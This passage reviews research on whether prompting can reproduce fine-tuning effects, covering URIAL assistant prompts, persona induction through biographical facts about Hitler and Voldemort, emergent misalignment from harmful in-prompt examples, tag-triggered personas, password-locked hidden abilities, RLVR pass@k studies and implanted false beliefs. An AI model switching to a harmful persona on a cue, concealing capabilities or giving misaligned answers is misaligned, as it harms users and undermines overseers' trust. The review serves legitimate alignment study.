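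## Attempts to reproduce fine-tuned behaviour by prompting

Prompting a model to express an emotion in a short text is easy. Researchers have also tried to reproduce other effects of fine-tuning by prompting alone: turning base models into assistants, giving assistants the identity of a historical figure, and making helpful models broadly harmful.

If a prompt reproduces the fine-tuned behaviour, the starting model was already capable of it, although training may have produced it in a different way. If the prompt fails, the wording may have been poor, the examples too few, or the context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) too small to hold enough of them.

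### Example dialogues for a base model

A base model may respond to a question by repeating it, adding further questions or giving an unhelpful answer. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used a fixed prompt, called URIAL, to try to make base models behave like assistants. It contained general instructions and three sample questions with answers, about 1,000 tokens in all. The answers imitated ChatGPT's style, with a friendly opening, a list of points and a summary. One question was how best to torture a friend who had stolen money, and the answer offered comfort, explained the ethical problem and made constructive suggestions.

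GPT-4 and ChatGPT then scored, on a scale of 1 to 5, six qualities of the models' answers to 1,000 requests, including helpfulness and safety. The averages were as follows.

| Base model | Question only | URIAL prompt | Official fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The prompt did better than fine-tuning for two of the three models. It did worse for Llama 2 7B, mostly in safety, where the prompted model scored 4.29 and the fine-tuned one 5.00. A longer prompt with eight examples raised the safety score to 4.97 but made the other qualities somewhat worse.

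Lin and colleagues also compared the models token by token. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B write an answer and checked how the base model ranked each token, given the question and the answer so far. The base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7 per cent of the time and in the top three 92.2 per cent of the time. Most of the exceptions were words of style or caution, such as "Thank" and "However", and they became rarer as the answer went on. Conditioning would predict this decline, because an answer that begins in an assistant's voice prompts the model to continue in that voice.

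However, two models can rank the same tokens first and still differ greatly in how often they write a given answer. A model that gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.99 will write exactly that answer 13 per cent of the time. A model that gives each token a probability of 0.9 still ranks each one first, but it will write that answer less than once in a billion attempts.

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested the URIAL prompt on more models. They used MT-Bench, a set of questions with follow-ups in which each answer is scored out of 10. With newer models, the prompt scored clearly lower than fine-tuning.

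| Base model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, fine-tuned | Second answer, URIAL | Second answer, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Part of the gap was due to the prompt. All of URIAL's examples stop after one question, so nothing in them suggests that a follow-up might come. When Zhao and colleagues used two-question dialogues instead, Llama 3.1 8B's score on the second answer rose from 5.31 to 6.44, and a further variant reached 6.71. For first answers, they searched a pool of 100 good examples for the most helpful ones. Adding three of these raised the model's score from 6.95 to 7.81, closing about two-thirds of the gap. Adding random examples stopped helping somewhere between 10 and 30 examples, although the context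 window had room for more than 200. Zhao and colleagues expect a larger search to find better prompts.

The same study also compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples, which is fairer than comparing three dialogues with a company's whole training programme. On first answers, the two methods did about equally well on Mistral 7B with up to 50 examples. On Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was ahead with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match the best prompt. But fine-tuning did better on second answers, even though its examples also contained only one question each. This difference should not exist if prompting and fine-tuning were the same update on the same evidence. One possible explanation is that examples placed in a row in a prompt are also evidence that the document is a list of one-question exchanges, whereas in fine-tuning each example is a separate text.

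Lin and colleagues sampled at temperature zero, always taking the most probable token, which also made prompting look more effective. At that setting, one version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL, so the examples added little. When Zhao and colleagues sampled at temperature one, the prompted model's answers got worse, while the fine-tuned model's answers stayed about as good. They suspect that the base model still gave too much probability to poor tokens. The ceiling on mixtures applies at temperature one, so URIAL's best results come from conditions where the test is unreliable. Those results show that a prompt can bring a base model's most probable answer close to an assistant's, but not that it reproduces the whole distribution. Fine-tuned assistants are known to concentrate their probability on far fewer continuations.

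Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, prompted OLMo-3-7B for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous text before any fine-tuning. Because a base model has not learned to obey system prompts, the researchers described a character in the third person, beginning for instance "Alex operates with intent to cause harm", and let the model continue a story in which Alex finds a neighbour's wallet. This produced usable persona vectors after only 0.22 per cent of pre-training, and these early vectors could still steer the finished assistant. The researchers conclude that post-training mostly adjusts how strongly a trait appears. They did not compare the strongest prompted text with a model fine-tuned for the same trait, but their results show that a search for prompts should include stories, since a base model may fail to follow an instruction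 to be evil and still write an evil character well.

### A persona from biographical facts

Fine-tuning a model on harmless facts about a historical figure can make it answer as that person on unrelated subjects. In the 2026 post *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues tried to produce the same effect without training. They gave Llama 3.3 70B Instruct a series of questions and answers about Hitler's life, none of which was political or named him. One answer gave his birthplace as Austria, near the German border. They then asked five questions about the model's identity, such as its name, and five open-ended questions from research on emergent misalignment. They varied the number of facts and asked every question twenty times for each number.

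Llama identified as Hitler about half the time after only six facts and nearly always after fifteen. Its average alignment score on the open-ended questions fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74, because many of those questions would get similar answers from either persona.

The share of answers given as Hitler followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that a simple Bayesian model also produces. If the odds that the model is writing as Hitler start at 1 to 729 and each fact triples them, they reach 1 to 27 after three facts, a probability of about 4 per cent. They are even after six facts and 27 to 1, or 96 per cent, after nine. Each fact adds the same amount of evidence, but behaviour changes most around the sixth.

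The curve doesn't prove that the model is choosing between personas, because a product would give the same curve if each fact added a constant amount to the logit of answering "Hitler", with no persona involved. The better evidence is that alignment on unrelated questions fell at the same point as the model's identity changed, since a persona would explain why the two changed together.

The same number of facts affected different models differently. GPT-4.1's rate of identifying as Hitler levelled off at around 90 per cent, and its alignment dropped only to between 70 and 80. But after a single example, GPT-4.1 answered as the murderous Terminator of the first film 44 per cent of the time, while Llama reached only about 30 per cent with 32 examples.

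Contrary evidence slowed the change, as selection predicts. Berczi and colleagues supplied this evidence as example exchanges, such as one in which a question about glasses gets the reply that an AI has no physical form and so doesn't wear any. They also used contrary examples to try to reverse fine-tuning. After two passes through 90 facts about Hitler, GPT-4.1 identified as him 71 per cent of the time, and contrary examples in the prompt recovered 68 per cent of the lost alignment. After five passes, it identified as him 99 per cent of the time, and the examples recovered only 14 per cent.

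The Bayesian model also predicts this resistance, so the resistance alone doesn't show that training has gone beyond what prompts can do. A rate of 71 per cent corresponds to odds of about 2.4 to 1, and 99 per cent to odds of 99 to 1. A set of contrary examples that divided the odds by twenty would lower the first rate to 11 per cent but the second only to 83 per cent. According to the model, further contrary examples should keep lowering the odds, although the context window might fill up before the rate becomes low.

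With four or eight contrary examples, however, the models from the first two passes identified as Hitler more often than with none. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the question-and-answer format resembled the training data, and so counted as evidence for the Hitler persona before the content of the examples could count against it.

Prompts also reproduced a persona that appears only on a cue. Berczi and colleagues put tags around the facts about Hitler and mixed them with untagged answers from an ordinary AI. When the next question had tags, Llama answered as Hitler almost every time, and without them it stayed closer to the assistant. Swapping the tags reversed this pattern. After fine-tuning with tags, GPT-4.1 answered tagged questions as Hitler 60 per cent of the time. Adding tagged contrary examples to the prompt reduced this to zero, while untagged ones raised it to 72 per cent. So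 apparently relevant contrary evidence in a prompt can fail to undo fine-tuning because it is in the wrong format.

Prompting failed with three other datasets from the original fine-tuning work, which concerned German cities, Israeli dishes and the names of birds. Even 90 examples caused essentially no change of persona. Berczi and colleagues think this is because these facts don't identify a single, well-known character the way a biography does. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why fine-tuning on the same data succeeded. The model may already have had the right persona but given it such a low initial probability that 90 examples were too few, or training may have built something new. Describing the intended persona outright in a prompt would help to decide, because if a description works where the examples did not, the persona existed before fine-tuning.

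### Harmful examples in the prompt

Examples in a prompt can also cause emergent misalignment. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, investigated which part of the prompt is responsible. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight reckless answers about personal finance or extreme sports. In one version, the prompt listed users' questions with these answers as the responses, and ended with a space for the next response. In another, the same answers appeared as excerpts from documents the model could consult.

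The table below shows how often the model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to the examples. For comparison, it includes the rates that *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports for models fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, finance or sports.

| Method | Medicine (%) | Finance (%) | Sports (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 26.8 | 34.5 | 27.3 |
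| Eight examples as prompts and responses | – | 28.6 | 31.4 |
| Same answers as documents | – | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Harmful documents, with an instruction to continue in the same way | – | 54.3 | 54.3 |

Eight examples were thus about as effective as fine-tuning, but the similarity in rates may be partly a coincidence. The rates come from different models, questions and judges, and nobody fine-tuned Gemini on the eight examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) warns that such rates depend heavily on the choice of questions, judge and thresholds. It also found, across 8 open models and 13 datasets, that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. A prompt may therefore produce the same overall rate as fine-tuning but different kinds of misbehaviour.

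The instruction to continue asked the model to keep the pattern, style, attitude and decision rule of the documents. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction-following could explain the result. With harmless documents of the same length, the instruction produced no misaligned answers. A fair search for what a mixture of personas can produce should include this prompt even if the model was only following instructions, because the prompt specified an attitude without dictating answers to the test questions.

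Of the other models that Liu and colleagues tried, Grok 4.1 responded to the examples, but GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 did not. A group of open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, and most of them refused or became incoherent. Fine-tuning can succeed where this kind of prompt fails, as Costa and Vicente's insecure-code training did with a Qwen3.5 model. However, that model was trained on thousands of examples, and refusal training may have made all these starting models harder to prompt than their base models.

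More examples did not always strengthen the effect in Gemini either. It was strongest with two to eight finance examples and weakened with longer prompts, as the model refused more often. This contradicts the simplest account, in which each example adds evidence for a malicious persona. A long run of harmful answers may also be evidence that the user is attempting an attack, which would favour a persona that refuses. In that case, adding more examples would not be enough to find the limit of what prompts can do.

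### How deeply a model adopts a persona

A model prompted to adopt a persona can identify itself as that persona and still behave like an ordinary assistant. In *Personascope*, Berczi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, in four ways: 32 facts in the prompt, a short system prompt telling it to be Voldemort and stay in character, fine-tuning, and fine-tuning with tags so that the persona appeared only when the tags were present. When asked who it was, each version answered as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with facts in its prompt refused, while the other three gave advice.

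The researchers score each version from 0 to 1 on persona-adoption depth and value drift. Persona-adoption depth combines five measures of identity, including how often the model claims to be the character, whether it keeps up the claim under pressure, and how rarely it admits to being an AI. Value drift combines six measures. Five concern refusals of harmful requests and answers to moral questions, and the sixth tests whether the character claims knowledge it should not have, such as Voldemort saying he knows Python.

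| How GPT-4.1 became Voldemort | Persona-adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 facts in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning with tags, tags present | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

The system prompt scored higher than fine-tuning on both measures, and a second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, ranked the methods in the same order. Value drift depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Of four rewordings, the three that told the model to role-play or stay in character reached depths of 0.91 to 0.96 and value drifts of 0.56 to 0.66. The fourth, "You are Lord Voldemort", reached a depth of 0.85 but a value drift of only 0.18. If it had been the only prompt in the study, fine-tuning would have appeared to change the model's values in a way that prompts could not.

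These figures allow a rough test of the mixture account. If both numbers are simple averages and GPT-4.1 with no prompt scores zero on each, then a mixture that uses the system prompt 60 per cent of the time, the 32 facts 26 per cent and no prompt 14 per cent scores 0.72 and 0.41, the same as the plain fine-tune. The summary scores are therefore no evidence that fine-tuning took the model outside any mixture of the base model's personas.

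On a few individual measures, including misalignment on questions from the insecure-code work, the plain fine-tune scored higher than the system prompt. A fixed-weight mixture of the prompts in the table could not match those scores. But nobody had optimised the prompts for the misalignment measure, and a prompt asking Voldemort to be frank about his political views might have matched the fine-tune on it.

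With the same system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 took on the Voldemort persona to a depth of only 0.35, while Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.96. Haiku rarely refused the identity questions but mostly kept answering as an assistant. Nobody fine-tuned it to be Voldemort, so the results don't show whether training would have gone further. Most scores rest on only eight samples per question, and rewording a question could change them greatly. One measure of whether a fine-tuned model still described itself in the persona's terms fell from 0.80 to zero when the researchers stopped using leading questions.

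The result conflicts with a common view in the field. Lambert writes in *Crafting Model Character and Products* that fine-tuning on personality data is more robust than prompting. A reader of *Personascope* made a similar objection, citing earlier work in which the two methods differed considerably under adversarial prompts, and asked whether larger models are simply better at following system prompts. The result and this view could both be true. *Personascope* tests whether the model keeps up its persona when asked to step out of character, but a determined user can apply much more pressure than that. Lasting longer under pressure would be an advantage of fine-tuning, though it need not involve behaviour outside the hull. On the Bayesian account, it takes more contrary evidence to displace a persona that has more evidence behind it, as was the case with the fine-tuned Hitler models.

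### What a prompt can change inside a transformer

Experiments can't test every prompt, but theory can help with those left untested. Language models are transformers, networks in which components called attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each position i, a head assigns a weight Aᵢⱼ to every position j it can draw on. The weights sum to one, and the head's output tᵢ is the weighted average of the vectors at those positions.

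Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023), worked out what happens when someone places extra material before the text. They concentrated on prefix-tuning, which supplies tuned vectors to every layer and is at least as powerful as an ordinary prompt or a soft prompt. Suppose the prefix is a single position that contributes the vector v₀ and receives a share a of the attention from position i. The other weights and the output become

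A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − a) · Aᵢⱼ

t′ᵢ = a · v₀ + (1 − a) · tᵢ

Suppose an attention head processing the word "tomato" puts 60 per cent of its attention on "salad" and 20 per cent on "red". A prefix that takes half of the attention reduces these shares to 30 and 10 per cent, so "salad" still gets three times as much as "red". The prefix can pull the head's output towards a fixed vector, but it can't make the head attend more to "red" than to "salad". Fine-tuning can, because it changes the parameters the head uses to compute attention.

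In a small experiment, Petrov and colleagues trained a transformer to sort numbers in ascending order. Its only attention head attended to the smallest numbers first. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order, but prefix-tuning could not, because the head kept attending to the small numbers. They conclude that a prefix can bring out or combine skills from pre-training but cannot teach a task that needs new attention patterns.

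The equations apply to a single layer whose other inputs stay the same, such as the first. A prefix can change that layer's output, which feeds into later layers, so their attention may shift in more complicated ways. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes substantially changed attention patterns in language models, and that longer prefixes changed them more. The prefixes still performed badly, which suggests that an inability to shift attention isn't the main reason prefix-tuning falls short.

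The limits on attention may matter less for personas than for sorting. A model that has learned to write both polite and rude characters can already produce rude text, so a prefix only has to elicit it. The limits would matter more if a fine-tuned disposition depended on a feature of the text that the starting model does not attend to.

### Prompts that can compute anything

Other theorems seem to show the opposite. A few months later, the same three researchers proved in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that a single attention head with a suitable prefix can approximate any continuous function. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that some transformer of fixed, finite size can compute any computable function given the right prompt.

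The second theorem is compatible with the earlier limits because it applies to a transformer chosen for the proof. That transformer works like a general-purpose computer, with the prompt as its program. The proof does not imply that Llama or GPT-4.1 works this way. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) likewise obtains short universal prompts for a specially designed eight-layer transformer with an unusual activation function. Once a transformer's weights are fixed, there can be tasks that no prompt will solve. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) shows how to construct such tasks for single-layer transformers.

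Hsu and Lai (2026) proved in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that one attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate a broad class of functions if it gets the right soft prompt. The prompt works much like a lookup table. Its vectors encode the function's values at many sample points, and for each query the layer attends mostly to the nearest entries and averages their values.

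This is consistent with the equations above. A prefix of one vector can move the output only towards that vector. With thousands of vectors, each query can weight them differently, so their combined effect on the output can vary almost arbitrarily from query to query. The relative attention within the original text does not have to change, because the answer comes from the prefix.

Such a table can require a very long prefix. With ten sample points along each dimension of the input, a function of three variables takes 1,000 entries and a function of ten variables takes ten billion. Hsu and Lai can reduce this length by using larger vectors or a wider network. The soft prompts that people tune in practice don't seem to work as tables. Petrov and colleagues found that longer prefixes behaved much like a single vector, because attention was divided among the prefix positions in nearly the same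 proportions whatever the input.

Prompts made of ordinary text are even more limited. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000 to the power of 32,000 ways to assign a one-token answer to every one-token question, but only 32,000 to the power of n possible prompts of n tokens. Giving every assignment its own prompt would therefore require prompts of at least 32,000 tokens, even if every prompt produced a different assignment.

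In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that no text prompt of reasonable length can make a transformer with fixed weights reproduce certain sets of questions and answers. They also show that a prompt much shorter than the task will usually not help a model that fails without one, while a much longer prompt can swamp the question, so that the model gives the same answer to every question of the same length. They recommend making the prompt's length roughly proportional to that of the answers.

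Finding the best text prompt is provably NP-hard, so no known method always finds it in a reasonable time as the problem grows. This result covers the worst case, and many useful prompts are easy to find. But it means that a failed search can seldom rule out a better prompt, however much computing power the search used.

These limits apply mainly to arbitrary tasks, in which knowing some of the answers doesn't help with the rest, and a persona is far from arbitrary. The two-sentence system prompt in *Personascope* contains almost nothing about journalists, chemistry or the limits of Voldemort's knowledge, yet it changed GPT-4.1's answers on many subjects. The prompt is too short to contain those answers, so most of the information behind them must have come from the model's earlier training. Reproducing fine-tuned behaviour with a short prompt is therefore much better evidence for selection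 than reproducing it with ten thousand tuned vectors, which could contain the behaviour themselves.

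## Separating new knowledge from new dispositions

A base model may fail to match its fine-tuned version because it lacks a fact. Suppose a company invents a vacuum cleaner called the Ostrel and fine-tunes a model on conversations in which an assistant recommends it. The fine-tuned model recommends the Ostrel in 80 per cent of answers to questions about cleaning. The base model never does, even when a prompt tells it to play a pushy salesman, because neither the prompt nor its training data contains the name. The fine-tuned model is therefore well outside the convex hull of the base model's behaviour under those prompts. But its character might still be one that the base model could already write.

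A model will recommend the Ostrel only if it knows the product's name and is inclined to promote it. Knowledge here means what a model can state or do when a prompt asks for it directly, including skills such as solving chess puzzles. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way when the prompt leaves the choice open. A model that describes the Ostrel accurately on request but never brings it up has the knowledge without the disposition.

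Only dispositions are directly relevant to personas. Any character can learn that the Ostrel exists, and the polite author from the earlier example would be just as polite after learning it. Learning a new fact, like learning the syntax of software tools, is evidence against the strict view but not against persona selection. It doesn't show whether training can make a character ruder than any prompt can.

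A gap in knowledge can also look like a disposition. Marks and colleagues imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may want the character to be wrong, or may not know the right figure. A model that gives dangerous medical advice after fine-tuning may be writing as a reckless doctor, or it may have learned false medical facts. If it still answers the same questions correctly when a prompt frames them as a medical exam, it is unlikely to have learned false facts.

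### The four-way comparison

An experimenter can separate new knowledge from new dispositions by putting the missing facts in the prompt. She tests the base model and the fine-tuned model, each with and without a fact sheet about the Ostrel, for four conditions in all. The results might look like this.

| How often the model recommends the Ostrel | No facts in the prompt | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
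| Base model | 0% | 10% |
| Fine-tuned model | 80% | 82% |

With the fact sheet, both models know about the product, so the remaining 72-point gap is a difference in disposition. The next step is to add a persona prompt to the base model's fact sheet, such as an instruction to write as a salesman on commission. If the rate rises to about 80 per cent, the base model lacked only knowledge. If a thorough search finds no persona prompt that raises the rate above 30 per cent, the disposition itself is probably outside the base model's range.

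The fine-tuned model also gets the fact sheet because the sheet may have effects of its own. If the sheet lowered the fine-tuned model's rate from 80 to 50 per cent, perhaps because it read like an advertisement and made sceptical replies more likely, it would probably lower the base model's rate too.

These figures can't show how much of the change is due to knowledge. If the base model gains the facts first and the disposition second, its rate rises from 0 to 10 per cent and then to about 80, so the facts seem to contribute 10 points. If it gains the disposition first, its rate stays at zero until it also gains the facts, which then seem to contribute the whole increase. The useful comparison is to hold the facts fixed and measure how far prompts can move the disposition.

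A second invented product would show how general the disposition is. Suppose both models get a fact sheet about the Brannock, a vacuum cleaner that never appeared in training. If the fine-tuned model promotes the Brannock too, it has become something like a salesman. If it promotes only the Ostrel, it has learned a habit tied to one name, and a salesman persona would describe it poorly.

### Skills and loaded facts

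The comparison works badly for skills that don't fit in a prompt. The rules of chess take a page or two, but nobody can write down everything a strong player has learned. If a base model with a chess manual in its prompt still plays badly, the manual may be inadequate, or the model may be unable to use it. There are also tasks that no prompt of reasonable length can make a given transformer perform.

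A model may have knowledge that a prompt fails to elicit. *The Elicitation Game* describes models that researchers trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Other prompts could recover the ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning could recover it on a coding task. An experimenter who relied on prompts would have wrongly concluded that these models couldn't write the code.

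Teaching a model some facts also gives it a disposition. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. A fact sheet with the same statement would presumably have the same effect on the base model, but it would supply the behaviour as well as the knowledge. The experiment is little evidence against persona selection, because a base model can already write German-speaking characters.

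Even facts that don't mention behaviour can change a model's persona, as the harmless details of Hitler's life did with Llama. A claim in the sheet that the Ostrel outperforms every rival would also give an honest adviser a reason to recommend it. One precaution is to write several versions of the sheet, including one where a critic of the product states the same facts. If the base model's recommendations depend heavily on who is speaking, the sheet conveys more than knowledge.

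### Eliciting and teaching

Training itself can provide evidence about what a model already knew. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, distinguish between eliciting a latent capability and teaching a new one. Both can start from the same test score, and both can improve with more data. Their proposed measure compares the model's loss during training with its loss at the end:

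EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. When losses are measured in bits, the excess description length (EDL) estimates how much generally useful information the model has learned from the examples.

Suppose two models each train on a thousand yes-or-no questions, and each model's loss falls from 1 bit per question to 0.1. The first model already has the skill and only has to learn what the task is. Its loss stays at 1 bit for ten examples and then drops to 0.1, so its EDL is 9 bits. The second model has to acquire the skill, and its loss falls steadily over all thousand examples. Its EDL is about 450 bits, even though both models start and finish with the same loss.

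*Bits That Count* found that eliciting a capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, in tests ranging from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked much of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measured the number of trained parameters instead. It found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training a few thousand to tens of thousands closed 95 per cent of it.

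Such measures are better suited to skills than to single facts. A random eight-letter product name contains only about 38 bits of information, so a model could learn something new and still have a very low EDL. But if every training prompt included the facts about the product, the model would not have to learn them, and its EDL would mostly reflect the inclination to promote the product.

The evidence on how much post-training teaches is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2025), who report that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in pre-training data, which suggests that post-training mostly draws on existing abilities. But they also cite a 2025 study by Donoway and colleagues in which small pre-trained models, fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles, appeared to learn to solve them from scratch. Fine-tuning can evidently teach some new abilities,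 so the claim that post-training only elicits existing ones is too strong as a general rule.

### What base models solve in many attempts

The largest dispute about elicitation concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether each answer is correct. Its main measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

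1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A problem that the model solves 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of being solved within 256 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their starting models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could.

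Lucky guesses can't explain much of this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 problems, they found at least one solution with correct reasoning. They conclude that this kind of training makes existing reasoning more reliable without adding new reasoning. Training on a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, did extend what a model could solve.

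Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the trained models can still lie outside every mixture of the base model's personas. Suppose each persona solves a certain problem 2 per cent of the time, and reinforcement learning raises the rate to 90 per cent. The base model has a 99 per cent chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts, so pass@256 shows no new ability. But no mixture of personas that each succeed 2 per cent of the time can succeed 90 per cent of the time.

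The improvement with one attempt isn't conclusive either, because Yue and colleagues deliberately gave the base models no worked examples. Better prompts might have raised the base models' scores, so the experiment doesn't show how well a base model's most capable mathematician persona would do.

#### Gains hidden by losses

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model can gain new abilities even while its pass@256 falls. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and followed the problems it had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but more problems that had been solvable were no longer solved. Chance alone would produce some of these changes. A problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts has a 77 per cent chance of going unsolved in one set of 256 attempts and a 23 per cent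 chance of being solved in the next.

The losses come from training on problems the model can already solve. If it succeeds once in eight attempts, its chance of success within 256 is almost 100 per cent. Further training can't raise that figure, but it concentrates the model's answers on fewer solutions. Chen and colleagues therefore tried updating the model only on problems it had failed on all eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on two harder tests. They then built a method that gives these problems most of the weight. The table compares this method with the same kind of training on all problems.

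| Test | Base model, 1 / 256 attempts (%) | All problems, 1 / 256 attempts (%) | Mostly unsolved problems, 1 / 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 / 96.2 | 76.5 / 94.4 | 75.6 / 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 / 78.5 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 37.1 / 78.5 |
| Minerva | 24.4 / 80.9 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 37.1 / 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 / 53.3 | 9.7 / 53.3 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

On the first three tests, the new method mainly avoids the usual losses. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a gain of 10 percentage points there amounts to three problems. When every attempt fails, the model has no correct solution to imitate, and the update can only make its wrong answers less probable. That can make a rare correct answer more likely without teaching the model how to find it.

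In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models in three rounds. In each round, they chose twenty problems near or beyond the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to them, and then used reinforcement learning. Across five starting models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The method extends what models can solve, but some of the new knowledge presumably came from the teacher.

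#### New procedures from old steps

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) ran a much cleaner test in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model from scratch on a game of rewriting letter strings, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. For example, one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", so a player can shorten "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". Solving the harder problems one rule at a time would take more than the 256 tokens allowed.

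Given 1,024 attempts per problem, the pre-trained model solved 10 of 16 problems at the first difficulty level, 3 at the second, 1 at the third and none at the fourth or fifth. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model only for correctly formatted solutions that ended in the right letter. After this training, the model could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a", and reused them on new problems.

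Abdulsalam and colleagues also repeatedly fine-tuned the model on its own successful attempts, a method close to the filtering discussed earlier. The model improved faster at first but then levelled off. A successful attempt can contain an invalid step that happened to do no harm, and a model trained to imitate the attempt learns that step too. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures, so it can suppress steps that are more common in failed attempts.

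In a similar experiment, researchers first taught Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits one gate at a time, with unfamiliar symbols for the gates. At four levels of difficulty where the gate-by-gate method was too slow, the model rarely solved any problems in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required, on 7 of the 9 circuits that allowed it.

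This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build procedures that the starting model almost never produces. But the starting model failed partly because of the token limit. It knew the individual steps and might have finished with more tokens. One could adapt the four-way comparison by listing the shortcuts in Qwen's prompt. If the starting model could then use them, training would have supplied information that fits in a few lines.

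Prior training seems to matter a great deal. In the string game, shortcuts appeared reliably only if pre-training had included runs of consecutive shortening steps. The same number of isolated steps was not enough. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) likewise found that models combined skills more successfully after reinforcement learning if they had first learned each skill separately.

The sceptical position still has support. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training improved the model's arithmetic by changing the distribution of final outputs and left its internal representations of reasoning errors largely unchanged. The two sides are partly studying different kinds of training. Ordinary runs on mathematics problems mostly make a model more reliable, while runs that reward combining known steps can produce new procedures. Neither result shows that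 reinforcement learning can create a new disposition, because all the tests measure whether an answer is correct.

### Implanted beliefs

Researchers can also give a model false knowledge through synthetic document fine-tuning. They generate many documents that treat an invented claim as true, then train the model to predict them. The documents need not contain conversations with an assistant, so the training can teach the model a claim about the world without demonstrating how to behave.

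*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 20 models with false facts implanted in this way and 13 models fine-tuned for other purposes. The researchers fed ordinary web text to each model and the model it was fine-tuned from, then compared their activations on the first five tokens. The differences revealed what the training was about, even though the text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false claims about baking, the differences corresponded to words such as "culinary". When the researchers amplified the difference and asked this model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about a method for baking cakes.

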